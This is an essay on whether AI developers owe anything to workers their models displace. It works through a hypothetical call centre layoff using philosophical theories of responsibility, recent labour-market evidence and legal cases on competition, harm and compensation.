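# Do AI developers bear moral responsibility for the workers their systems displace?

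## What does it mean to hold an AI developer responsible for a lost job?

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. One model can draft a contract, write software or talk a customer through a refund, and businesses now use these models for a good deal of work they used to pay people to do. Some of those people lose their jobs, and others keep a job with fewer hours or lower pay. All of these losses are usually called displacement. Whether developers owe displaced workers anything is a question for moral philosophy, though compensation law and the economics of new technology also bear on it. People disagree partly because they use the word "responsible" to mean several different things.

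### From the developer to the worker

A developer rarely deals with the people whose work its model takes over. Commonly, a software vendor pays the developer to use the model and builds a product around it, for example by connecting it to customer records and limiting what it may promise. A deployer, often the worker's employer, buys the product, uses it and decides what happens to the staff. Customers may get a quicker or cheaper service, or a worse one, and the deployer's savings depend on customers accepting it. The state makes the rules on dismissal, taxes the companies involved and pays benefits to people out of work. Sometimes a developer sells directly to an employer, and a developer that replaces its own support staff with its model is also the deployer.

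Suppose a hypothetical call centre with 1,000 agents buys a system built on a developer's model and lays off 400 of them. The arguments below all use these 400 workers as their example. The developer trained the model and set its price. The vendor turned the model into a system that can answer phones. The call centre's managers used the gain to cut the payroll, though they could have shortened the queues or waited for people to leave voluntarily. The state allowed the dismissals. Each of these parties can truthfully point to someone else's part in the layoffs.

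Nwulu and Adepoju (2026), in *Tripartite Accountability in AI-Driven Workforce Displacement*, describe a "responsibility vacuum". They cite a review of 245 sets of AI ethics guidelines, in which those that dealt with job disruption offered no enforceable standard for allocating responsibility. Under their own scheme, employers should invest in their staff early, workers should retrain and organise, and governments should bring policy up to the pace of adoption. The scheme gives developers no separate place. That may be an oversight, or it may reflect the reasonable view that a supplier two steps away from a dismissal has no special part in dealing with it.

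Leaving responsibility vague can make it less likely that anyone helps. The political theorist David Miller (2007), in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, cites studies of bystanders in which a man who collapses in the street is more likely to get help when there is one passer-by than when there are six, perhaps mainly because none of the six would be answerable for his death. Miller was writing about states that stand by during humanitarian disasters, but the mechanism isn't limited to states. He says an authority can solve the problem by assigning tasks to particular bystanders, or people can come to share a norm about who should act first. A legislature could assign responsibility for helping the 400 agents, and the moral argument about developers is an attempt to find the norm.

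This differs from a better-known puzzle about AI, the "responsibility gap". Kyle van Oosterum (2025), in *Automated Technologies and Artificial Intelligence*, explains it through the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber car hit and killed in Arizona in 2018. If a machine acts in ways that nobody could foresee or control, the argument goes, then neither its engineers nor its operators are responsible, and neither is the machine, which cannot feel guilt. The chapter goes on to argue that the law of negligence, or a rule of liability without fault, can close the gap. The call centre case is different because somebody decided to lay off 400 agents, while nobody decided that the car should hit Herzberg. The difficulty in the call centre is that so many people made choices that led to the layoffs.

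### Four things the word can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four meanings of "responsible": having the duties of a role, causing something, having the mental capacity to answer for one's actions, and being legally liable. He illustrated them with a 1968 story about a sea captain, which Deborah G. Johnson reprints in *Responsibility*, an encyclopedia entry. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, and the courts found him responsible for the deaths.

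Role duties fall mainly on the deployer here, because the call centre employs the agents and the developer does not. Capacity matters mainly as a condition of blame. Four senses of responsibility remain to consider for the developer: causation and liability, both from Hart's list; blame, which Johnson treats as a further sense of the word; and what Miller calls remedial responsibility, a duty to help put a bad situation right.

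Something can cause a loss without being at fault or even having a mind. A storm can sink a ship, and Johnson says that a person who unknowingly presses a button that sets off a bomb has caused the damage. In this sense the developer is plainly one of the causes of the layoffs, along with the vendor and the managers. It is harder to say how much the developer contributed. If a rival's model would have worked as well, or if the call centre was about to move the work abroad, most of the 400 workers would have lost their jobs anyway.

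Miller's notion of outcome responsibility is more demanding. Jamie Draper (2018) sets it out in *Responsibility and Climate-induced Displacement*, in an argument about people whom climate change drives from their homes. Agents bear outcome responsibility for any result of their actions that a reasonable person in their place would have foreseen, whether or not they intended it. A developer that advertises to call centres by quoting the payroll they will save easily meets this test for the layoffs that follow. A developer that sells access to thousands of vendors could foresee that some layoffs would follow, but not which ones, and it is debatable whether that is enough.

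Responsibility covers credit for good effects as well as obligations for bad ones. Miller (2008) defends the polluter-pays principle in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, partly on the ground that people should answer for their impact on their surroundings, good or bad. On that view, a developer that takes credit for the hours its model saves would have some trouble denying responsibility for the resulting dismissals. But the comparison with pollution holds only if a lost job is the kind of damage that calls for a remedy, which is very much disputed.

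Blame requires more than a foreseeable result. On Johnson's account, we typically blame people when they could understand and control what they did, they did something they were not supposed to do, and that act or omission caused the harm. Her example is a night guard who forgets to check a bank's door and so lets in a burglar. The second condition is the hard one to establish for the developer, because building a system that answers calls cheaply doesn't seem, on its face, to breach any duty to the call-center agents it displaces. It harms them by setting back their interests, but it wrongs them only if it violates a right or a duty owed to them.

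A developer is easy to blame for lost jobs when its lie led to them. Suppose it knew that its model made up refund rules but told the vendor that the model was reliable, and the call centre dismissed 400 agents because of that assurance. The developer has done wrong, but the party it deceived was its customer, and the agents' complaint against it would have to depend on the customer's. If the developer had told the same lie but the call centre had not believed it and had bought nothing, the developer would still be at fault for lying, but it would not be to blame for any lost jobs.

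Liability means having to pay, or at least answer, for a loss. Liable people are often also to blame, but not always. Van Oosterum points out that a driver who runs into the back of a car that braked for no reason may be legally liable without being blameworthy. Under fault-based liability, the victim has to show that somebody acted negligently or meant to do wrong. Strict liability removes that requirement. Lawmakers choose it when they think leaving victims without redress is worse than making someone pay who is not fully responsible. A legislature could in principle charge the developer for each dismissed agent without accusing it of wrongdoing.

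Tadros (2020), in *Distributing Responsibility*, describes a widespread view that the fairness of making people pay compensation varies with their responsibility for the harm. On that view, a developer should pay less the smaller its part in the layoffs, and a flat charge on every developer looks crude. Adams (2014), writing on responsibility without fault, instead traces such duties to the fact that people count on one another for outcomes. Someone who must make good a loss without being at fault typically had an earlier responsibility to prevent it. I think this shifts responsibility back towards the employer, since the call-centre agents counted on their employer for their living and hardly on a developer they never dealt with.

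Remedial responsibility starts with the people in trouble. As Draper summarises the theory, Miller first asks whether it would be morally unacceptable to leave them as they are, and then looks for whoever should act. Six kinds of connection can pick out a responsible party: moral responsibility for the situation, outcome responsibility, plain causation, having benefited, having the capacity to help, and sharing a community with the people who need it. In the case of the 400 agents, these connections pick out different parties. The developer, the vendor and the call centre all helped to cause the layoffs and all gained from them. The state gained little, but it has the capacity to help and it represents the agents' community. Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, notes that Miller gives no connection priority and concedes that "there is no algorithm" for weighing them, so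 the theory can't be used to calculate the developer's share.

Remedial responsibility produces some results that the other senses cannot. An agent who finds similar work within a month needs no rescue, while one who loses a home may, so a remedial duty could cover some of the 400 and leave out others whom the same model displaced. The duty can also fall on someone who did not cause the loss. A rich developer whose model no call centre uses might still have some reason to contribute, simply because it can afford to. Miller built the theory for nations, and Brooks argues that it should extend to other groups, such as organised religions. Extending it to companies needs a separate defence.

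### The company and the people in it

So far "the developer" has meant a company, but some philosophers doubt that a company can be to blame for anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), they doubt it because they think blame requires a bad intention or a faulty choice, and only individuals have minds that can form these. Jan Narveson holds that only individuals can literally bear full responsibility. Peter French argues, by contrast, that a corporation is more than a crowd because it has decision procedures, defined roles and standards of conduct that it enforces. Christian List and Philip Pettit set three conditions for holding a group responsible, which they think some groups can meet: the matter must be serious, the group must know what it is doing, and it must control what it does. The encyclopedia entry concludes that they don't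 explain the control condition.

The dispute over whether a company can deserve blame matters less for the 400 workers than it might seem. A duty to help is forward-looking and requires no finding of guilt, so someone who thinks the idea of corporate blame is confused can still accept that a company should contribute to retraining. The law also holds companies liable as a matter of routine. Only the claim that the developer deserves blame needs a theory of group minds or some substitute.

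Even if the company is to blame, French argues, nothing follows about whether any particular member is. A researcher who spent two years improving the model's grasp of regional accents may never have heard of call centre software, and Johnson observes that engineers on large projects often cannot understand everything they are building. The executive who chose call centres as a market and wrote the pitch about payroll is in a different position. Joel Feinberg, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, would have us consider how much initiative each person took, how important their task was and how much authority it carried. The same factors apply to investors. A fund that pressed the company to go after call centres did more than a saver whose pension includes the shares.

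Individuals can bear a cost without bearing blame, however. Miller argues that a team member who deserves a share of what the team produces also shares responsibility for the costs it imposes on others, and can properly be made to pay. Uwe Steinhoff (2014), in *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models*, rejects the models of collective responsibility that Miller builds for nations, whatever kind of group they are applied to. Whoever is right, the money a company pays out comes from its shareholders, from its staff through their pay, or from its customers through the price. If the accent researcher holds stock, she too would bear part of a charge on the developer for the 400 lost jobs.

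What the developer owes the 400 call centre workers depends on how much they lost, and on whether losing a job to better technology wrongs workers or only harms them. It also depends on whether the developer displaced them or only made it possible for the call centre to do so, and on how much the developer could have done to prevent the loss. It depends too on whether wider economic gains can justify the loss, and whether profiting from it creates an obligation to the workers.

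## How many workers has AI displaced, and how much do they lose?

Nobody has a reliable count of the workers AI has displaced. The United States has the most current data, and it had no mass unemployment in late 2026. Hiring was weak, and employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). But unemployment was 4%, and in one week 181,000 people filed first-time claims for unemployment benefits, the fewest since 1969 (Marketplace, *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow*, 2026).

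The clearest sign of harm is among people in their early twenties, in the kinds of work that language models do well. Even for this group, economists disagree about how much of the harm AI has caused.

### Fewer jobs for the young

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026, first released in August 2025) uses ADP's records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a language model could do, and tracks how many people of each age work in each group.

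Overall, the sample shows no widespread displacement. Employment rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the group of jobs most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 employed in 2022). Older workers have no comparable gap.

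By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown. Earlier versions of the paper led with 13% and 16%, but the economists calculated those figures with a different method, so comparing them with the 19% overstates how fast the shortfall grew.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers quit or were dismissed from exposed jobs fell after 2022, at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. The only contrary finding Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention comes from Hyman and colleagues (2026), who report suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

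The 400 call centre agents are therefore not the typical casualties so far. A more typical one is the 23-year-old who would have applied to the call centre but finds that it isn't hiring. She has lost no job, so on the usual definition AI hasn't displaced her. Neither the call centre nor the developer could pick her out from everyone else who might have applied. A duty to pay severance would not cover her, but a duty to fund help for young jobseekers would.

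### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. The obvious rival explanation, that higher interest rates made it more expensive for firms to expand, fits the data poorly. Rates rose steeply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, but adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to them barely changes the result. Young workers' employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, and 17.8 points lower after the adjustment.

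Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to 9.1 points. Adjusting for education, interest rates and remote work together leaves a gap of 8.0 points with a standard error of 5.7, which is too imprecise to rule out zero. These results are hard to interpret. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, but language models are especially good at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

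There are other reasons for caution. *AI-Exposed Jobs Deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank and colleagues, 2026) reports that exposed occupations had already diverged from the rest at times before 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this, but point out that by November 2022 the exposed occupations were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position, so the later fall can't be a return to normal. The gap is also wider in their sample, which leans towards larger firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys.

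The best evidence that AI caused the fall in young workers' employment comes from how people use it. The economists used Anthropic's records of requests to its model Claude, which separate requests to do a task from requests for help with it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but there was no such pattern where they mostly ask for help. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that difference.

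Researchers can test this more precisely in Denmark because they can see which workplaces have adopted AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a revision of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, uses surveys of workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support. The economists ran the surveys with the national statistics office and linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. In the second round, in late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded.

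Humlum and Vestergaard use difference-in-differences, which takes the change in pay among people who adopted chatbots and subtracts the change among similar people who did not. Simply comparing the two groups' pay would mislead, because workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than non-users but had also earned more before chatbots existed. After accounting for that earlier gap, the effect on pay and hours is close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. The effect is not statistically significant in any of the 11 occupations, although the estimates for single occupations are much less precise.

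Young Danes lost ground in several exposed occupations, much as young Americans did. But workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not reduce their share of young workers any more than workplaces that didn't. Even on the least favourable reading, adoption could explain about 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of jobs, or a little under a quarter. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the wider economy may be responsible, or that firms froze hiring in anticipation of AI without having adopted it. If firms did freeze hiring, those young people missed out on jobs because of expectations about AI, before it could do the work, and anyone who had promoted those expectations would share some of the responsibility.

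The Danish study is the better test of cause, but its data stop in December 2024. Since then models have gone from mostly answering questions to carrying out long tasks on their own, and the American gap has kept widening. Comparing adopters with non-adopters can also miss harm that reaches both. A call centre without AI might lose its contracts to a rival that has it, and its staff would count as non-adopters. Humlum and Vestergaard think such spillovers were small, partly because 99.5% of non-adopters told them chatbots had not affected their earnings. The study is therefore good evidence that chatbots did little to Danish pay and jobs up to 2024, but it is only weak evidence about their effects in 2026.

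### What employers say

The other way to count displaced workers is to ask the companies that let them go. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, collects the reasons US employers give when they announce job cuts. Employers cited AI for 54,836 cuts in 2025, according to the firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). They cited it for 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026, about 21% of all announced cuts, and for 214,218 since tracking began in 2023, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

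These numbers are small for the American labour market. Over eleven months, employers attributed fewer job cuts to AI than there were first-time claims for benefits in that one record-low week. The numbers also vary widely from month to month. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May (CME Group, 2026), roughly 1,300 in October and 20,992 in November. The companies citing it in November included consumer goods makers and insurers as well as technology firms (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

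Not every announced job cut is a dismissal. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, and some of that reduction will presumably come from people retiring or leaving. Nobody checks the reasons companies give for cuts either, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out. The article also quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, who sees no replacement of workers "en masse" in the data.

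Employers have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's role in layoffs. A chief executive who hired too many people in good times would rather tell investors that the company is ahead on AI than admit to misjudging demand. Another might not mention AI because doing so would alarm the remaining staff and attract bad press. A law that charged companies for each worker AI displaced would give them a financial reason to keep quiet too.

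The overall trend in layoffs is little help in measuring how many workers AI has displaced. Announced cuts fell by 41% from the first eleven months of 2025 to the same months of 2026, but Blumenfeld's figures imply that more than half of that fall came from government, where cuts dropped by 92%. The drop in government cuts has little to do with whether AI is replacing private office workers.

The hypothetical call centre shows how far off a count can be. If its managers announce 400 layoffs and blame AI, all 400 enter the Challenger total for AI, even if half would have happened anyway because a big client left. If the managers call it restructuring, none do. If they stop replacing people who quit, the payroll may shrink by 400 without any announcement or dismissals. Payroll records would show the fall in employment but not the reason for it.

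### What losing a job costs

Workers who lose their jobs usually lose much more than the pay they miss while unemployed. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, used administrative records from Pennsylvania to follow long-serving workers who left distressed firms. The workers' long-term losses averaged 25% of earnings a year, and were large even for those who found new jobs at similar firms.

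Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, added up such losses over twenty years, giving less weight to later ones. Men who lost a steady job in a mass layoff lost an average of 1.4 years of their previous earnings when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. For an agent on $40,000 a year, that would be $56,000 or $112,000, and for all 400 agents, about $22 million or $45 million. These figures are probably too high for a call centre, where many people stay only a year or two and have less seniority to lose, but they give a sense of what full compensation might involve.

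Some of the damage is to health. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched Pennsylvania work records to death records. Among men with long service, death rates were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after displacement and still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later. If an increase of that later size lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose between a year and a year and a half of life expectancy. These men lost their jobs in the 1970s and 1980s, many as Pennsylvania's heavy industry was collapsing, so the figures may not carry over to younger office workers. But they suggest that the harm of losing a job is not purely financial and that a few months' pay would not cover it.

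All three studies look mainly at firms that cut staff or got into trouble, whatever the reason. Workers could be worse off when a machine takes over the work itself, since other employers of the same skill are likely to cut back too. The closest precedent is the telephone operator. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies how AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switching in more than half of the US telephone network between 1920 and 1940. Cities switched at different times, so the paper could compare cities that had already lost the work with cities that had not.

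Operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women until mechanisation eliminated most of these positions. Young women who came of age afterwards were about as likely to work as those before them, because clerical and service jobs grew enough to make up for the loss. But ten years after mechanisation, women who had been operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

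So far, AI has had roughly the reverse effect. Experienced workers in exposed occupations have mostly kept their jobs, while newcomers have had trouble getting in. As models improve, experienced workers may lose their jobs as well. Newcomers may also find other work, as the young women of the 1930s did. We can't use the studies of earnings and mortality to determine how much newcomers have lost, because everyone in those studies already had a job.

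### Three forecasts

People disagree about what developers owe partly because they disagree about what will happen next. Tawil (2026) sorts the forecasters into three camps in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade. They think that models will soon handle most of the tasks in most office jobs, that employers will adopt them quickly because they are cheaper than people, and that too few new jobs will appear. Executives at several AI developers hold this view. As evidence for it, Tawil cites an OpenAI test of professional tasks in which expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work at least as good as a human professional's 83% of the time.

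The "patient" expect the same process to take several decades. They argue that models fail at long and complicated jobs, that they make too many unpredictable mistakes for companies to trust them unsupervised, and that companies take a long time to reorganise around any new technology. Some of their evidence is out of date. Tawil mentions ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles on which the best models scored under 1% at its launch in March 2026 (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The point about slow reorganisation has held up better. In Denmark, most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots by late 2024, and mostly responded by giving people different tasks.

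The "excited" expect AI to create more work than it destroys, because cheaper services would raise demand, people would spend the money they save on other goods and services, and new kinds of business would open. Some of them, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, think the market will do this on its own. Others, such as the economist David Autor, think it could happen with the right policies but might not.

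Unemployment of 4% doesn't refute any of the three, since even the alarmed are talking about the next several years. But if the alarmed were right, some of the moral questions would change. Most help for displaced workers assumes they can find another job. Wage insurance, for example, tops up the pay of someone who has taken a worse job, but does nothing for someone who can't find one. The 400 agents would need an income, possibly for good. It would then be hard to separate what a developer owed them from the larger question of how to share the wealth of an economy that no longer needs most people's work.

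It would also be harder to leave the problem to the state. The case for doing so rests partly on the state's ability to help, and states raise much of their money by taxing wages. If wages shrank and AI profits grew, some of that ability would shift to the companies making the profits.

Each worker would also lose more. In Davis and von Wachter's figures, losing a job costs about twice as much when unemployment is high, so the harm to the 400 agents depends partly on how many other people lose their jobs at the same time. A developer could contribute to a much worse outcome without doing anything differently, because its competitors were selling similar systems to other companies.

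Even if optimists are right that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, that would not defeat the agents' claim either. The new jobs could go to other people, as they did after AT&T mechanised its exchanges. The country would then have gained, but many of the 400 might still be worse off ten years later.

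## Is losing a job to a better technology a wrong or only a harm?

A developer can leave 400 people worse off without breaking any obligation to them. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the standard account of the difference between harms and wrongs in *Harm to Others* (1984). People have an interest in whatever they have a stake in, such as their health, savings or job. An event sets back that interest if it leaves them worse off in that respect than they would have been. An act wrongs people if it violates their rights. When Feinberg asked what the criminal law could forbid as harmful, he counted only setbacks that were also wrongs. But he also recognised an ordinary sense of "harm", in which an earthquake or a plague can cause enormous harm. Losing a job is a harm in that sense.

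A person can be harmed without being wronged, and the reverse is also possible. If customers start sorting out their own refunds on a web page and the call centre closes, the agents are harmed, but no customer has violated their rights. Feinberg mentions the reverse case of a broken promise that happens to leave the other person better off. Suppose a manager promises an agent a transfer to a new branch but gives the place to a friend, and the branch shuts a month later. The manager has wronged the agent, even though she is better off for having stayed put.

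Whether the agents were wronged or only harmed affects what they can demand. Cornell (2020), in *Competition Wrongs*, explains that people who have been wronged can resent it personally and ask for an apology or compensation, while everyone else can only disapprove. Someone who has only been harmed may badly need help, but showing who should give it takes a further argument. *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* describes a popular view among theorists of tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) on which punishment responds to the wrong and compensation to the harm. If that view is right, the agents might have a claim to money without being owed an apology.

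### The case for harm without wrong

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others, but he adds in the last chapter that such harm is not always a good enough reason. Anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. Yet "society admits no rights, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to be spared this, because people in general do better when everyone can pursue their aims without being deterred by such losses to others. Mill thinks society should step in only against fraud, treachery and force.

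Mill defends competition because it serves the general interest, so his defense would not cover a kind of competition that left most people worse off. If the most alarming forecasts about AI came true, his followers would have to reconsider. Mill also remarks that bad social institutions often create such conflicts of interest, though some would arise under any institutions.

English judges had reached a similar rule more than four centuries earlier. In 1410 two masters of a Gloucester grammar school sued a man who had opened another school in the town. Their quarterly fee for each child had fallen from 40 pence or two shillings to 12 pence, according to Boston University School of Law's *Legal History*, a database of medieval law reports. Justice Hankford answered that there can be damage without legal injury, or *damnum absque injuria*. A miller who loses profit because a neighbour builds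 a second mill has no case, though he would have one if the neighbour stopped the water from reaching his wheel. Justice Hill thought having a second competent teacher was charitable and a relief to the people. The two masters lost and had to pay a penalty for suing.

The masters also said they held their posts from the local prior, who had the right to appoint them. The judges replied that the masters had no estate in the office, which they held for no fixed term. Most American call centre agents are in a similar position, since their employers can dismiss them at any time for almost any reason. If the job is not the agent's property, a rival who wins the employer's money has not taken anything that belonged to the agent.

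By the end of the nineteenth century the courts had applied the rule to much rougher competition. Several shipping lines in the China tea trade formed an association and gave rebates to merchants who used only its members. They shut out the Mogul company, and when it sent ships to load tea, the association sent more ships and undercut it. In *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co* (decided 1891, reported 1892), the House of Lords held that Mogul had no right to sue. Canadian courts had still not rejected the decision a century later, according to *The Evolving Tort of Conspiracy to Restrain Trade Under Canadian Common Law* (Ross, 1996). British competition law, however, would now forbid the cartel. The law on which ways of ruining a rival are allowed is therefore partly a matter of policy, and Parliament could tighten it for AI as it did for cartels.

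Mill and the judges rely heavily on the public benefits of competition. The Kantian philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives a reason that does not depend on them. On his view, people's bodies, abilities and property are their own means, and people are free as long as nobody else decides what to do with those means. To wrong people is to use or damage their means without their consent. If a shopkeeper had a right that his neighbours keep buying from him, he could decide how they spent their money, and they would be less free. So nobody can have such a right unless the neighbours have granted it by contract. Cornell quotes some of Ripstein's examples of harm without wrong: an inventor with a better mousetrap takes a competitor's customers, a hotel closes and the restaurant next door suffers, and the people at the front of the queue fill the bus.

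The 400 agents sell labour, and the call centre is their customer. On Ripstein's argument, the call centre did not wrong them by buying from someone else, unless it had promised not to, and the developer did not wrong them by offering it an alternative. The developer can be seen as the agents' competitor, because the call centre was choosing between two ways of getting its phones answered. Economic competition has always included rivalry between "suppliers of labour", one of four kinds that Wolff takes from the philosopher H. B. Acton. If the call centre had sent the work abroad, the agents would have lost just as much, but few people think that the foreign workers would have wronged them.

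Ripstein's argument is less favorable to rich companies than it looks. It rests on independence, and someone who survives only on charity is not independent of the people who give it. For that reason Kant, as Ripstein reads him, requires the state to tax those who have enough in order to support those who do not. So although the agents have no right to their jobs, they have a right not to depend on private charity to survive.

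### Guns, lies and broken promises

Samuel Keeble made his living catching wild ducks at a decoy pond. Early in the eighteenth century, a neighbour called Hickeringill fired guns from his own land to frighten the ducks away. He argued that he had not trespassed and that Keeble did not own the ducks, but in *Keeble v Hickeringhall* Chief Justice Holt found for Keeble. Holt accepted that anyone may open a second school and draw pupils from the first, as in Gloucester, but said that the new master may not shoot at the pupils to keep them away from the old school.

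It would be hard to accuse most developers of this sort of malice. They want the call centre's money, and the agents' loss is a by-product, even when developers sell the system as a way to cut payroll. Lord Justice Bowen dealt with a similar charge in the Court of Appeal in *Mogul Steamship* (1889). He found that the shipping lines had meant no more harm than was necessary to carry the whole tea crop, and had only pursued "to the bitter end a war of competition". A developer would come closer to Hickeringill if it offered the call centre a discount for dismissing the agents who were trying to form a union.

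Bowen also said that nobody can justify damaging another person's trade by fraud or misrepresentation. That bears on the developer that hid that its model tended to make up refund rules. The developer plainly wronged its customers, but it never lied to the agents. If every wrong violates a right, it wronged the agents only if they had a right that nobody deceive their employer, which would be a strange right for them to have.

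Cornell rejects the assumption that every wrong violates a right. His main evidence is the American law of competition. Coca-Cola sold a juice with "pomegranate blueberry" in large letters on the label, though it was 99.4% apple and grape juice and 0.3% pomegranate. POM Wonderful, which makes real pomegranate juice, sued, and in 2014 the Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Coca-Cola had misled only shoppers and had said nothing about POM, which had no right to those shoppers' business. But POM lost sales because of the label, and in such cases courts base damages on the competitor's losses.

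Cornell's explanation is that people generally have to answer for the harm they cause. Competitors get a limited exemption because competition produces better and cheaper products, but they lose it when they do something that defeats that purpose. A competitor who suffers as a result then has a grievance of her own. The agents are in POM's position here. They were selling a service, and they lost the business because their customer believed a lie about a rival product. On this account, they would have a complaint of their own even if the call centre was content with the savings and didn't care about the invented refund rules.

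This raises a problem, which Cornell admits. If anyone who loses out because of the lie can complain, so can the café where the agents bought their lunch. Cornell would limit claims to people who would really have been better off without the lie, and to what courts can manage in practice. Someone who finds that too generous can still hold that wronging people means violating their rights, and say that the developer acted badly without wronging the agents. But on either view the complaint covers only lies that lead to people losing their jobs. A sincere forecast that AI would soon do most office work is not a lie, even if it led employers to stop hiring and turned out to be mistaken. The complaint also doesn't apply to an honest developer whose model really does answer calls better than the agents.

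Other kinds of cheating might also make displacement a wrong. Cornell describes a California limousine company that sued Uber for undercutting it by unlawfully treating drivers as contractors. In 2019 a judge let the suit proceed, although the labour law exists to protect drivers, not rival firms. If a developer could charge low prices because it had broken the law, for instance by unlawfully training its model on recordings of the agents' calls, it might wrong the agents in a similar way, regardless of what rights they had in the recordings.

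A promise can create the right that Ripstein says workers otherwise lack. Suppose the call centre signed an agreement with its staff ruling out compulsory redundancies before 2028. If it dismisses them in 2027, it wrongs them, however good the new system is and however soon they find better jobs. Most workers have nothing so definite. A manager who says the company is like a family has probably promised nothing. An assurance that everyone who helps to install the new system will keep their job is harder to discount, especially if some agents turned down other work because of it.

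The call centre made these promises, so it is the one breaking them. A developer could share in the wrong by talking the call centre into it, since Bowen lists deliberately bringing about a breach of contract among the things competition doesn't excuse. American courts sometimes go further. In the 1970s a Florida man called Leroy Azar followed the customers of his former employer, a property company, and persuaded them to cancel their purchases and buy from him. The customers had a legal right to cancel within three days, but the court still held Azar liable. Cornell thinks he would probably not have been liable if he had warned them off as a concerned citizen. Anthropic or OpenAI would not be in Azar's position merely because a customer broke its word to its staff, but a salesperson who knew about the no-redundancy agreement and planned a way round it might be.

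### Harms that are allowed but must be paid for

In November 1905 a steamship was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore out. The waves threw the ship against the dock repeatedly, causing $500 in damage. In *Vincent v Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court found that the crew had been right to stay, but still made the shipowner pay for the damage.

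Feinberg gave a similar example in a 1978 article. A backpacker caught in an unexpected blizzard in the mountains breaks into a locked cabin, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Nearly everyone thinks the backpacker may do this but owes the owner something for the food and furniture. Many philosophers would say the backpacker *infringes* the owner's rights without *violating* them.

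If displacement worked like this, a developer could owe the agents money without having done anything wrong. That would suit people who think the agents bear too much of the loss but are unwilling to say that building a useful machine is wrong. Whether displacement does work like this depends on which features of the two cases create the debt.

All of the actions are permissible, assuming an honest developer and no broken promises. They also involve a choice to save one party at another's expense. The Minnesota judges said that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and flung it against the dock. The owner owed money because the crew had deliberately kept the ship at the dock. The call centre's managers made a comparable choice when they used the savings to cut the payroll. The developer's choice was less direct, since it sold a system that others could use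 in several ways.

Consent complicates the comparison. The backpacker could not ask the owner, and there was no time to negotiate in the storm. The agents could in principle have bargained for severance pay when they took the job, so one might say they accepted the risk. But in practice, applicants for call centre work take the contract on offer, and the agents never had a chance to bargain with the developer.

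The developer also faces no emergency. If a freezing hiker has to pay, a company seeking profit surely should too, but only if it has also taken something it has to pay for. The dock belonged to Vincent, and the food and furniture belonged to the owner of the cabin, but the agents' jobs did not belong to them in that way.

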